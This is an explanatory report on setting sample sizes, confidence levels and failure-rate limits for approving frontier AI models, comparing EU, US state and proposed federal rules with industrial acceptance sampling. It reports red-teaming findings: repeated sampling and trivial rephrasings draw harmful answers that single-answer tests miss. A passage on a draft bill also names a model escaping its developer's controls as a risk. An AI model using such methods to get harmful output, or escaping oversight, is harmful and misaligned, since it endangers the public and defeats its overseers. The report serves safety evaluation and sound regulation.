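# Sample sizes and confidence levels for approving AI models before release

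## What a numerical release standard has to specify

A numerical release standard for artificial intelligence (AI) sets how often a model may fail in some defined way and still be released. It also sets how confident the regulator must be, based on test evidence, that the model stays within that limit. Suppose testers send a new model 300 harmful requests, take one answer to each, and find no harmful answers. The regulator can then say, at a 95% confidence level, that the model answers requests of this kind harmfully less than about once in 100 times. Lower failure rates remain plausible, because a model that answers harmfully once in 200 requests would still give no harmful answers in such a test about 22% of the time, and a model that does so once in 1,000 would give none 74% of the time. The regulator must still decide whether a rate of once in 100 is acceptable, which is a value judgement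 that can't be settled with statistics.

The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, uses the term in much the same sense. These models are awkward to regulate because they are general-purpose. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and carry out tasks on the web, so nobody can list beforehand everything users will ask of it.

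Pre-release evaluation means testing a model systematically before the public can use it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the usual procedure for harmful outputs. Testers assemble a set of adversarial prompts, score the model's responses for harm, compare the outcome with earlier models or a threshold, and publish the result.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. A test of 300 prompts with no failures would be one piece of evidence in such an argument. Applying the method to AI is difficult. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*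 (2026) points out that older safety cases relied on stable designs and known failure modes, which modern AI systems lack.

### What the regulator has to fix

The regulator has to set seven things before testing starts: the type of failure to count, the trial unit (what counts as one independent test), the population of uses to sample, the failure-rate limit, the confidence level, the sample size and the acceptance number (the most failures a sample may contain and still pass). Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that a public authority must set the limit and the range of inputs in advance, because neither follows from engineering. They compare the choice to aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours for functions such as flight control, and note that no major AI framework contains a comparable number.

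A failure limit of "1 in 100" means little unless the standard also specifies the judge that scores the answers and the cut-off score for a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used an automated judge to score each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. With a cut-off of 0.5, borderline answers would also have counted, and the same models might have had higher failure rates.

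The same experiment shows how much a result depends on the trial unit. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests from a public test set, StrongREJECT, to five small open models. When each model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful answer to one request (0.3%). When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request with the usual randomness switched on, 17.9% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer from Olmo-3-7B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74.0%. The single-answer figure is closer to what a user who asks once would see, while the repeated figure describes what a user can get by asking many times. If a standard said "no more than 1 in 100" without specifying the unit, Olmo-3-7B would meet it on the first count and fail it on the second.

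Published reports do run into this problem. Kaur looks at Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an earlier model, which reported harmful responses for four of 328 prompts. Counting each prompt as one trial gives a useful 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate. But the testers drew five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not say how many of those were harmful, so the failure rate per answer, which is the rate users experience, cannot be calculated. A trial can also be much larger than a prompt. In Kaur's account, when an expert sends a hundred probes and shapes each one by the reply to the last, the whole sequence counts as one trial.

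A standard also has to specify the population of prompts it covers. A clean result bounds the failure rate only for the kind of prompts that testers drew, unless there is a reason to extend it to others. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This doesn't establish that the test prompts are unlike real attacks, because a test set could differ greatly from ordinary queries and still resemble what attackers send. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which leading models switched between refusing and complying at rates of 5% to 20% after trivial changes of phrasing, so a population without rephrasings omits much of the risk.

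The other four items are numbers. Once the regulator has chosen the limit, the confidence level and the acceptance number, it can calculate the sample size from them.

### From the limit to the number of tests

A regulator can make two kinds of error. False acceptance means approving a model whose true failure rate exceeds the limit. Statisticians call its probability the consumer's risk, since the public lives with the result. False rejection means refusing a model that was good enough, and its probability is the producer's risk. The names come from factory inspection, where inspectors accept or refuse a whole batch after checking a sample. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives 0.01 to 0.2 as the typical range for either risk, which is too wide to give a regulator much guidance.

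The simplest plan is the zero-failure test, in which a single failure means rejection. Call the failure-rate limit p and the number of trials n, and suppose that the trials are independent and that each has the same chance of failure. A model exactly at the limit gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − p, and through all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The regulator wants that probability to be no larger than some small number α, which is one minus the confidence level:

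(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(α). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it turns the inequality round:

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1 in 100 at 95% confidence, this is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so the test needs 299 prompts. A model worse than the limit is even less likely to pass than one exactly at it, so α is the maximum consumer's risk for any model that should fail. The 300 clean answers are one more than the test needs at 95% confidence, but 99% confidence would require 459.

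When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p, which can be worked out in one's head. It follows that n trials without a failure give an upper confidence bound of about 3/n, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at 95% confidence. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical paper. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no catastrophic complications. None of the published series it examined included a major injury to a blood vessel that caused a patient to lose their life or a limb, and the rule gave upper bounds from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains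 that drug regulators also use the rule for side effects that no trial participant has had.

These are the sample sizes for a zero-failure test:

| Failure-rate limit | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

In the table, making the limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many tests, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 1.5 times as many. This is because the number of tests is almost proportional to 1/p, where p is the limit, but depends on α only through its logarithm. Even 99.9% confidence at a limit of 1 in 100 takes just 688 prompts. A regulator who wants to look strict can therefore demand more confidence without adding many tests, so the limit is the more important thing to debate. Raising the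 confidence level from 95% to 99% while leaving the limit at 1 in 100 still allows a model that gives a harmful answer to one in every 101 harmful requests. If such requests arrive a million times a day, that is nearly 10,000 harmful answers daily.

Existing tests mostly fall near the top of the table. The largest of the eight evaluation suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, too few for a limit of 1 in 1,000. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi frame the same problem as a formal test of whether a model's rate is below a stated threshold, and they find several widely cited evaluations too weak for the thresholds implied by their own policy claims. The effort needed to meet a row's requirement again depends on the trial unit. A computer can send 2,995 prompts in an afternoon, but running 2,995 separate expert attack campaigns is impractical.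 The formula also assumes that trials are independent. Prompts written from a few templates violate that assumption, so more of them are needed.

### What "95% confidence" does not mean

The calculation for the 300-prompt test assumes a model at the limit and gives how often that model would pass. It does not give the probability that the tested model is within the limit, so it is a mistake to read the result as a 95% chance of that. Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who proposed confidence intervals, insisted that the 95% describes a long sequence of intervals from valid studies, never a single interval, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) note in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* attributes the misreading to confusing what holds before anyone has seen the data with what holds afterwards. *Inferences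 of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports misreadings of confidence intervals in every group that researchers have studied, including people with long experience.

The two readings can differ widely, as an invented example shows. In it, 1,000 models are submitted for approval under a failure-rate limit of 1 in 100, of which 900 have a true rate just over the limit and 100 have a rate of 1 in 1,000. All of them take the 299-prompt test. About 5% of the models over the limit pass, which is 45, and about 74% of the others pass, which is 74. So 45 of the 119 approved models, or 38%, are over the limit, although the regulator applied a 95% confidence level. If 100 models were over the limit and 900 had the lower rate, fewer than 1% of the approved models would be over it. The same test gives different results because the mix of submitted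 models changed, and the confidence level contains no information about that mix.

To calculate the probability that a particular model is safe, the regulator needs a prior, which is a stated belief about the failure rate before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend using one openly, and warn that cautious upper bounds can cause problems when used in later calculations. An upper bound of 1 in 100 is the highest failure rate consistent with the data at the chosen confidence level, and after a small test it is high mainly because the test was small. A regulator who multiplies it by the expected number of requests gets a pessimistic upper limit on the harm, and should not present it as a forecast. However, choosing a prior for a new kind of model is contentious, and a developer and a regulator will rarely choose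 the same one. That is a fair reason to write the standard in terms of confidence levels, while remembering that they are not probabilities that the model is safe.

### When the test does turn up failures

The rule of three applies only when there are no failures. Otherwise, the standard tool is the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, bound. Given k failures in n trials, the upper bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability exactly α. With k = 0, this is the zero-failure formula solved for p, so zero failures in 300 trials give an upper bound of 0.99% at 95% confidence. One failure in 300 raises the bound to 1.57%, or about 1 in 64, and the model no longer meets a limit of 1 in 100. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies these bounds to the probability that a language model answers a given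 prompt harmfully.

A standard should name the statistical method as well as the numbers, because the choice of bound can matter as much as the choice of limit. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for averages of any scores within a fixed range. For counts of rare failures, it requires far more trials than the exact method, because its sample size grows with 1/p² rather than 1/p, where p is the limit on the failure rate. At a limit of 1 in 1,000 and 95% confidence, a run with no failures would need about 1.5 million trials under Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 2,995 under the exact method.

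### The cost to a good model

The calculations so far limit only the risk of approving a model that fails too often. A zero-failure test can also reject a model that is well within the limit. If the limit is 1 in 100 and a model's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, its chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure is 0.999²⁹⁹, or 0.74, so it fails the test about 26% of the time. To pass 19 times out of 20, the model would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 5,800, far below the stated limit.

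Allowing one failure eases this. A model at the limit must still pass no more than 5% of the time, and it now has two ways to pass, with no failures or with exactly one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ α

If one failure is allowed, the smallest sample that keeps the consumer's risk within 5% for a limit of 1 in 100 is 473 prompts. The good model then fails about 8% of the time, compared with 26% when no failures are allowed. Allowing two failures raises the sample to 628 and lowers the good model's chance of failing to below 3%. The consumer's risk is 5% or just under in all three plans, so the extra prompts protect only the developer. Automated trials are cheap, so the developer should run the extra ones. For the gravest harms, a regulator may still insist on zero failures, since it is hard to approve a model in public after watching it give a usable answer to a request for a weapon. That choice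 rests on a view about the harm rather than on the sampling arithmetic.

The regulator must settle the acceptance number before testing begins. Suppose a developer plans for 299 prompts and no failures, sees one failure, and then asks to go on to 473 under the one-failure rule. Each rule alone keeps the consumer's risk at 5%, but using them in sequence passes a model at the limit about 7.6% of the time. If the developer can instead repeat the 299-prompt test with fresh prompts until the model passes, the risk rises to 14% over three attempts, and a report that showed only the last attempt would still give the confidence level as 95%.

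## What AI rules and developers' reports require today

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the frontier-model laws of California and New York set a failure-rate limit, a confidence level or a minimum number of tests. Developers mostly decide for themselves how much test evidence is enough. The laws do use numbers to define which models and harms they cover. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's law treats a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

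### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to document their adversarial testing. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers who neglect them. The "state of the art" standard depends on what other developers do, so if the best current practice were 300 prompts for each type of harm, 300 would be enough, whether or not a limit of 1 in 100 was acceptable.

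Developers can show compliance by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's Safety and Security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models.

Under the chapter, each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. For each systemic risk, it defines measurable tiers, usually levels of capability, and decides which are unacceptable. It then adds a safety margin in case the tests missed something. The margin must be appropriate to the risk, but the chapter doesn't specify its size.

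That allows very different decisions on the same data. Suppose a developer's unacceptable tier begins where a model completes some dangerous task in 25% of attempts, and the model succeeds in three attempts out of 20. The observed rate is 15%, ten percentage points below the tier, but the 95% upper confidence bound is 34%, well inside it. A regulator who wanted the margin to cover sampling error would have to specify that the upper bound, not the observed rate, must stay below the tier.

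The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators and said not to expect any in the final version. The drafters deliberately left out numerical targets and tightened the reporting commitments instead. The final text does, however, require developers to report some serious incidents within two days and keep records of their risk management for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

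Under the final chapter, developers will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler method shows that systemic risk can be "conclusively ruled out". That phrase sounds stricter than it can be in practice. No finite number of clean tests can rule out a risk by itself, because the upper confidence bound shrinks with more testing but never reaches zero. Someone therefore has to judge when the remaining risk is small enough to ignore.

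The chapter is more specific about how testers should work. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the chapter's requirements on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show everything it can do. Testers must use methods at least as good as the state of the art and match the abilities of likely misusers, for example by giving the model tools, more computing time or further training. A model that fails a task when asked plainly may succeed with better tools, so a confidence bound from a weaker test is valid only for that test.

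Independent outsiders must also assess the model unless the developer has already shown it to be about as safe as an earlier one, or could not find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing*, 2025). The Code calls models in the first group "similarly safe or safer". Developers judge similarity partly by comparing benchmark scores, but the Code sets no numerical margin for how close the scores must be. A developer whose model qualifies can avoid both outside testing and publishing a summary of its safety report. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has published a template for frameworks under the Code, with example wording and placeholders for the developer to fill in. The template has separate sections on accepting risk, similarly safe models and rigorous evaluation.

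The AI Act also requires AI systems in high-risk uses, such as medical devices and law enforcement, to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, found no adopted standard, guideline or court decision that explains what level is appropriate. European standards bodies are drafting a technical standard on accuracy, but the same researchers expect it to cover procedure, such as how to choose and document a measure. Developers would still decide what error rate is acceptable, and the authority that enforces the law would make the final decision.

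### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers therefore set their own thresholds, which can put those that make precise commitments at a disadvantage. A developer that promised a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence would have to keep to that, but if it promised only to keep risk low, a violation would be much harder to prove.

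New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers do not have to comply with it yet. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, compares the California and New York laws with a newer one in Illinois and finds that all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus, in the states and abroad, that developers should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Outsiders can check test results against a threshold in a published framework only if the framework contains one.

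### Who would write the numbers under the federal proposals

The federal government has so far worked through a voluntary agreement. On 3 December 2026, the Trump administration's AI task force and the heads of AI companies set deadlines under an accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) names the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. They are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, before the control standards, which are due in January.

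*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills before Congress, all of which would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe as formalising what the administration already does in effect. Independent verification organisations would carry out the assessments. Of the three bills, this one would put the most pressure on the regulator to settle on a pass mark, because it would need a basis for refusing approval.

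The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal use and release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast capabilities grow, which would require a different kind of number. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, few would apply before mid-2028.

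Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It also uses independent verification organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin put forward the original version in July, which already relied on model cards, risk frameworks and audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Verifiers under such a law could apply different pass marks to similar models, since no federal rule would set one.

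Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report such a risk. Labs could pay these evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The draft sets no numerical threshold for the probability of harm, so two evaluators could agree that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills more than 50 people within a year, yet disagree about whether that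 risk is foreseeable and imminent.

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who tests | Who sets the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; Code voluntary | Developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | Developer |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developer, with any outside help it chooses | Developer |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | Independent verification organisations | Federal regulator, through its approvals |
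| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Government |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Pending | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal standard |
| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced | Registered evaluators, whom labs may pay | Law sets the size of harm; no probability |

Much of the work under a federal law would probably fall to the Commerce Department's AI centre, formerly CAISI and now CAISSI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on an earlier proposal for a pre-release check, argued that such a check is only as strong as the centre's staff and tools. It also said that with about five frontier labs, government testing might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. That independence is in some doubt. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, staff at the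 centre have been reporting informally to a White House office. If a centre sets pass marks under political direction, developers and the public have reason to want those marks published before the tests begin.

### What developers report

To check a result against any limit, a reader needs the number of trials and the number of failures. Kaur looked for both in nine public documents from frontier developers, including the Claude 2 model card, and found only one result on a yes-or-no measure of harm that gave exact figures for both. None of the nine reported how far the trials depended on one another. Kaur describes the review as preliminary, and nine documents are a small sample, but a regulator applying even a modest limit to these disclosures would have had almost no usable data.

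Readers need the number of failures and the number of trials, not just the percentage, to judge whether a model meets a limit. Suppose two developers each report that 0.5% of harmful requests produced a harmful answer, but the first saw one failure in 200 trials and the second saw ten in 2,000. The exact upper bound at 95% confidence is 2.35% for the first and about 0.85% for the second, so only the second model passes under a limit of 1%.

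Scoring rules cause a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers' 2025 reports includes "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 10% of single attempts would score about 41% if the attempts were independent. That score can't be compared with a threshold written for single attempts, and a reader who missed the label would greatly overestimate how often the model succeeds.

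Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries for each type of harm. Besides the trial unit and the two counts, developers would report the number of answers drawn per prompt, an upper confidence bound, and the smallest effect, set in advance, that the test was designed to detect. They would also report how often the same test finds the harm in a model known to be capable of it. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether the model is safe or the test is weak. Kaur notes that labs routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the rate. Most of the other entries need no new experiments, since the developer already has the data when it writes its report.

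NIST and Britain's AI Security Institute have both published statistical methods for evaluations, which help testers calculate uncertainty but don't set an acceptable rate. Kaur also reviewed the evaluation programmes of the institute and METR, along with Anthropic's safety policy, and found that they did more to check whether good behaviour carries over to new kinds of prompt than to ensure that samples were large enough or resembled real use.

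### Whether to write numbers into rules now

If a rule requires only "appropriate" testing, an auditor would struggle to fail a developer for using too few prompts. Suppose two developers both report that they tested for some harm and found none, one with 30 prompts and the other with 300. At 95% confidence, the upper bounds on the rate of harm are about 9.5% and 1%, but both developers could claim to have met the rule. The lack of independent evaluation makes this worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors the companies choose. In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the Senate to require independent audits and to have the government, rather than the companies, set binding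 safety standards. The coalition's letter did not ask for numerical requirements, but a binding standard without them would leave the companies much of the discretion the letter sought to remove.

Those who want to wait argue that the tests are not good enough to deserve legal force. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act say that the technology is hard to measure and changes faster than a law can, and they would rather have competing verifiers who answer for real-world results. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) favour much stricter outside audits, but they also worry that auditing could turn into box-ticking or fall behind the industry. A number can make this worse if it measures the wrong thing. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of an app that claims to detect skin cancer with 99.8% accuracy. If two people in 1,000 have the cancer, an app that tells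 everyone they are healthy would meet a legal requirement of 99.8% accuracy while missing every case.

A fixed test for AI models would have the same weakness. If a statute allowed no more than 1 harmful answer in 100 on a named public set of prompts, developers could train their models on those prompts, and the scores would improve whether or not the models became safer. Kaur thinks public test sets inevitably become less useful in this way and recommends that independent bodies keep private ones.

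This is a good argument against putting a particular test, or a permanent limit, into a statute. It is much weaker against requiring developers to publish their counts, intervals and pass marks, because those requirements would still make sense if every current test were replaced next year. The limits themselves could go into standards that a specialist body revises regularly. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which a non-profit would oversee AI auditors as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the auditors of American companies, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Such a body would still have to choose the first set of numbers and give reasons that hold up against objections from developers whose models failed.

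## Acceptance sampling and how its numbers are set

Acceptance sampling is a method from manufacturing in which a buyer accepts or refuses a batch of goods based on tests of a random sample. Engineers have been choosing defect limits, risks and sample sizes for it since the late 1920s, and the record shows which choices were made for a reason and which out of habit.

The buyer first defines the batch, or "lot". The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the US military standard MIL-STD-105E, says that a batch should, as far as practicable, contain items of one type, made under essentially the same conditions and at essentially the same time. An inspector draws n items at random, tests them and counts how many are defective. If the count is no higher than the acceptance number c, the buyer accepts the whole batch, including the items nobody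 tested. Otherwise the buyer rejects the batch, and the supplier may have to take it back or check every item.

### The operating characteristic curve

The worse a batch is, the less likely it is to pass. An operating characteristic curve plots the probability of acceptance against the true defect rate. For a large batch with defect rate p, it is the probability of finding c or fewer defective items among n:

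P(accept) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to i = c

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. When c is zero, the sum reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the formula used in the zero-failure test.

For batches of 1,201 to 3,200 items, one common plan takes a sample of 125 and allows five defective items. A tightened version, for suppliers whose recent batches have failed, allows only three. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives both plans, and the formula gives their curves:

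| True defect rate | Chance of acceptance, five allowed | Chance of acceptance, three allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 98.8% | 88.0% |
| 3% | 82.6% | 48.1% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 12.4% |
| 7.3% | 10.0% | 1.6% |

Buyers and suppliers usually describe a curve by two of its points. The acceptance quality limit (AQL) is the highest average defect rate the buyer will tolerate over a series of batches, and batches at the AQL usually pass. Both plans in the table have an AQL of 1.5%. The lot tolerance percent defective (LTPD) is the defect rate at which a single batch has only a small chance of passing, usually 10%. For the plan that allows five defective items, the LTPD is 7.3%, nearly five times the AQL.

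A failure-rate limit for an AI model corresponds to the LTPD. The 299-prompt test, for example, has an LTPD of 1% with the consumer's risk set at 5%. A regulator who mistakenly wrote the limit as an AQL would get far weaker protection. For an AQL of 0.10%, the smallest sample the military tables allow is 125 items, and a batch passes at that size only if none of the sampled items is defective. A batch with 1.8% defective, 18 times the AQL, would still pass that test one time in ten.

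The size of a batch has little effect on its chance of passing unless the batch is very small. The Hanford Engineering Development Laboratory's *Acceptance Sampling Plans* (1973), a standard for the US Atomic Energy Commission, gives the example of a batch with 5% defective items that passes if a sample of 20 has no failures. The probability of passing is 0.355 if the batch contains 1,000 items and 0.358 if it is infinitely large. The same arithmetic therefore applies to a model that will answer an unlimited number of requests.

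### From telephone parts to ISO 2859

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig drew up their sampling tables at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the late 1920s and early 1930s. They assumed that inspectors would check every item in a refused batch and replace the defective ones, which let them compare plans by the total amount of inspection. A larger sample adds inspection to every batch, while a smaller one of equal strictness sends more good batches to full inspection. One set of tables gives the plan with the least total inspection for a chosen LTPD, and the other does so for a chosen limit on the average defect rate after inspection.

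In an example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, inspectors check 134 items from a batch of 1,000 and pass the batch if no more than three are defective. Otherwise, they inspect the whole batch. If 1% of the items are defective, the batch passes 96.6% of the time, and inspectors check 163 items on average. If 5% are defective, it passes 7.8% of the time, and the average rises to 933. Inspectors could therefore choose the sample size based on cost once someone had chosen the LTPD and the consumer's risk. Dodge and Romig set that risk at 10% throughout their LTPD tables.

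During the Second World War, the US armed forces needed to accept munitions without inspecting every one. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* traces the present standards to Army tables from the early 1940s, Navy tables from the end of the war, and research by a statistical group at Columbia University. In 1950 these became MIL-STD-105A. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted a later version in 1974 as ISO 2859, and the Pentagon cancelled its own standard in 1995 in favour of civilian ones. According to NIST, the basic tables stayed the same through these revisions.

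The current international version is ISO 2859-1, part 1 of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). This third edition appeared in January 2026 and replaced the 1999 edition. It adds a way for good suppliers to have some batches accepted without inspection, and it replaces the printed operating characteristic curves with instructions for calculating them. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, reports that the American counterpart, Z1.4, is also due for revision.

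### Custom and cost behind the 5% and 10% risks

By convention, the producer's risk is 5% and the consumer's risk is 10%. *Attribute Sampling Plans* says both figures come from experience with sampling plans. The Department of Defense describes consumer's risks of 10% and 5% as "commonly used", and ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), the final draft of the new edition, says the consumer's risk is usually 10%. None of these sources derives the figures from the harm a bad batch causes.

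Cost is mainly a reason to depart from the customary risk levels. *Attribute Sampling Plans* suggests a consumer's risk below 10% when defective items are costly, and a producer's risk below 5% when rejecting good batches is costly. The AQL also reflects cost. The Hanford Engineering Development Laboratory describes acceptable quality as a compromise between a purchaser who wants perfection but can't afford it and a supplier limited by "the capabilities of men and machines".

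The military tables don't hold the producer's risk at 5%. A batch exactly at the AQL fails 1.2% of the time under the plan that allows five defective items in 125, but about 12% of the time under the plan for an AQL of 0.10% that allows none. The Department of Defense acknowledges that the risk varies with sample size and tells users to consult the operating characteristic curve.

A regulator of AI models can't justify a 10% consumer's risk by its long industrial use alone. A factory that buys defective parts may find them later and return them, and the next batch gives it another chance to catch a careless supplier. The convention also puts twice as much risk on the consumer as on the producer, which is hard to justify when a failure could injure people who never agreed to the purchase.

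### Switching rules and the pressure on producers

ISO 2859-1 is designed to influence suppliers as well as sort batches. ISO states that its purpose is to use the "economic and psychological pressure of lot non-acceptance" to keep a supplier's average quality at least as good as the AQL, while limiting the consumer's risk from an occasional poor batch. The pressure comes from switching rules, which make inspection stricter or lighter according to the supplier's record.

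Under the military version, a supplier starts on normal inspection. If the buyer refuses two out of five or fewer consecutive batches, inspectors switch to tightened inspection, and they switch back after five acceptances in a row. If refusals on tightened inspection reach five, sampling stops until the supplier has corrected the problem. A supplier can move to reduced inspection after ten acceptances in a row if the samples contained few enough defects and production is steady. In the example above, reduced inspection would cut the sample from 125 items to 50.

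The new ISO edition adds skip-lot inspection for producers with good quality controls. Once ten batches in a row have met the criteria, inspectors test two randomly chosen batches out of every five, and the buyer accepts the others without inspection.

These rules can protect a buyer far better than any single test. If a supplier's batches are always 3% defective, twice the AQL in the table, normal inspection alone would accept 83% of them. Switching between the normal and tightened plans lowers the long-run acceptance rate to about 54%, according to a formula in *Attribute Sampling Plans*, even without the stopping rule. Once on tightened inspection, this supplier has an 88% chance of being stopped because five batches are refused before five in a row are accepted. For a supplier exactly at the AQL, the chance is only 2%.

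### Whether a model release is an isolated batch

The switching rules need a long series of batches, and ISO limits the standard to batches from one producer using one production process. A separate part, ISO 2859-2, in ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), covers a unique batch, a series too short for switching rules, and batches that a supplier resubmits after inspection. The buyer chooses a "limiting quality", which works like the LTPD, and the tables give a plan with a consumer's risk of about 10% at that quality and a producer's risk of no more than 5%.

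A new frontier model is much closer to the isolated batch, because developers release few such models and often change the training process between them. A developer that released one every three months would take two and a half years to collect the ten acceptances needed for reduced inspection. If a regulator approves a poor model, everyone who uses it is also exposed until the developer fixes or withdraws it, whereas the good batches in a long series dilute the defects from one poor batch.

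The developer may still see the release as one of a series. The 1985 edition of ISO 2859-2, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, had a procedure for a batch that the supplier regards as part of a continuing series but the consumer receives in isolation. This procedure was available only on specific instruction. Otherwise, the standard treated the batch as isolated for both sides.

Small updates to an approved model are more like a continuing series of batches, and a regulator could reasonably test them less after several in a row have passed. The EU Code of Practice already does something similar when it exempts "similarly safe or safer" models from outside testing. But skip-lot inspection picks the batches to inspect at random, so a supplier can't know which will be skipped, whereas a developer can often work out before release whether its model will qualify for the EU exemption.

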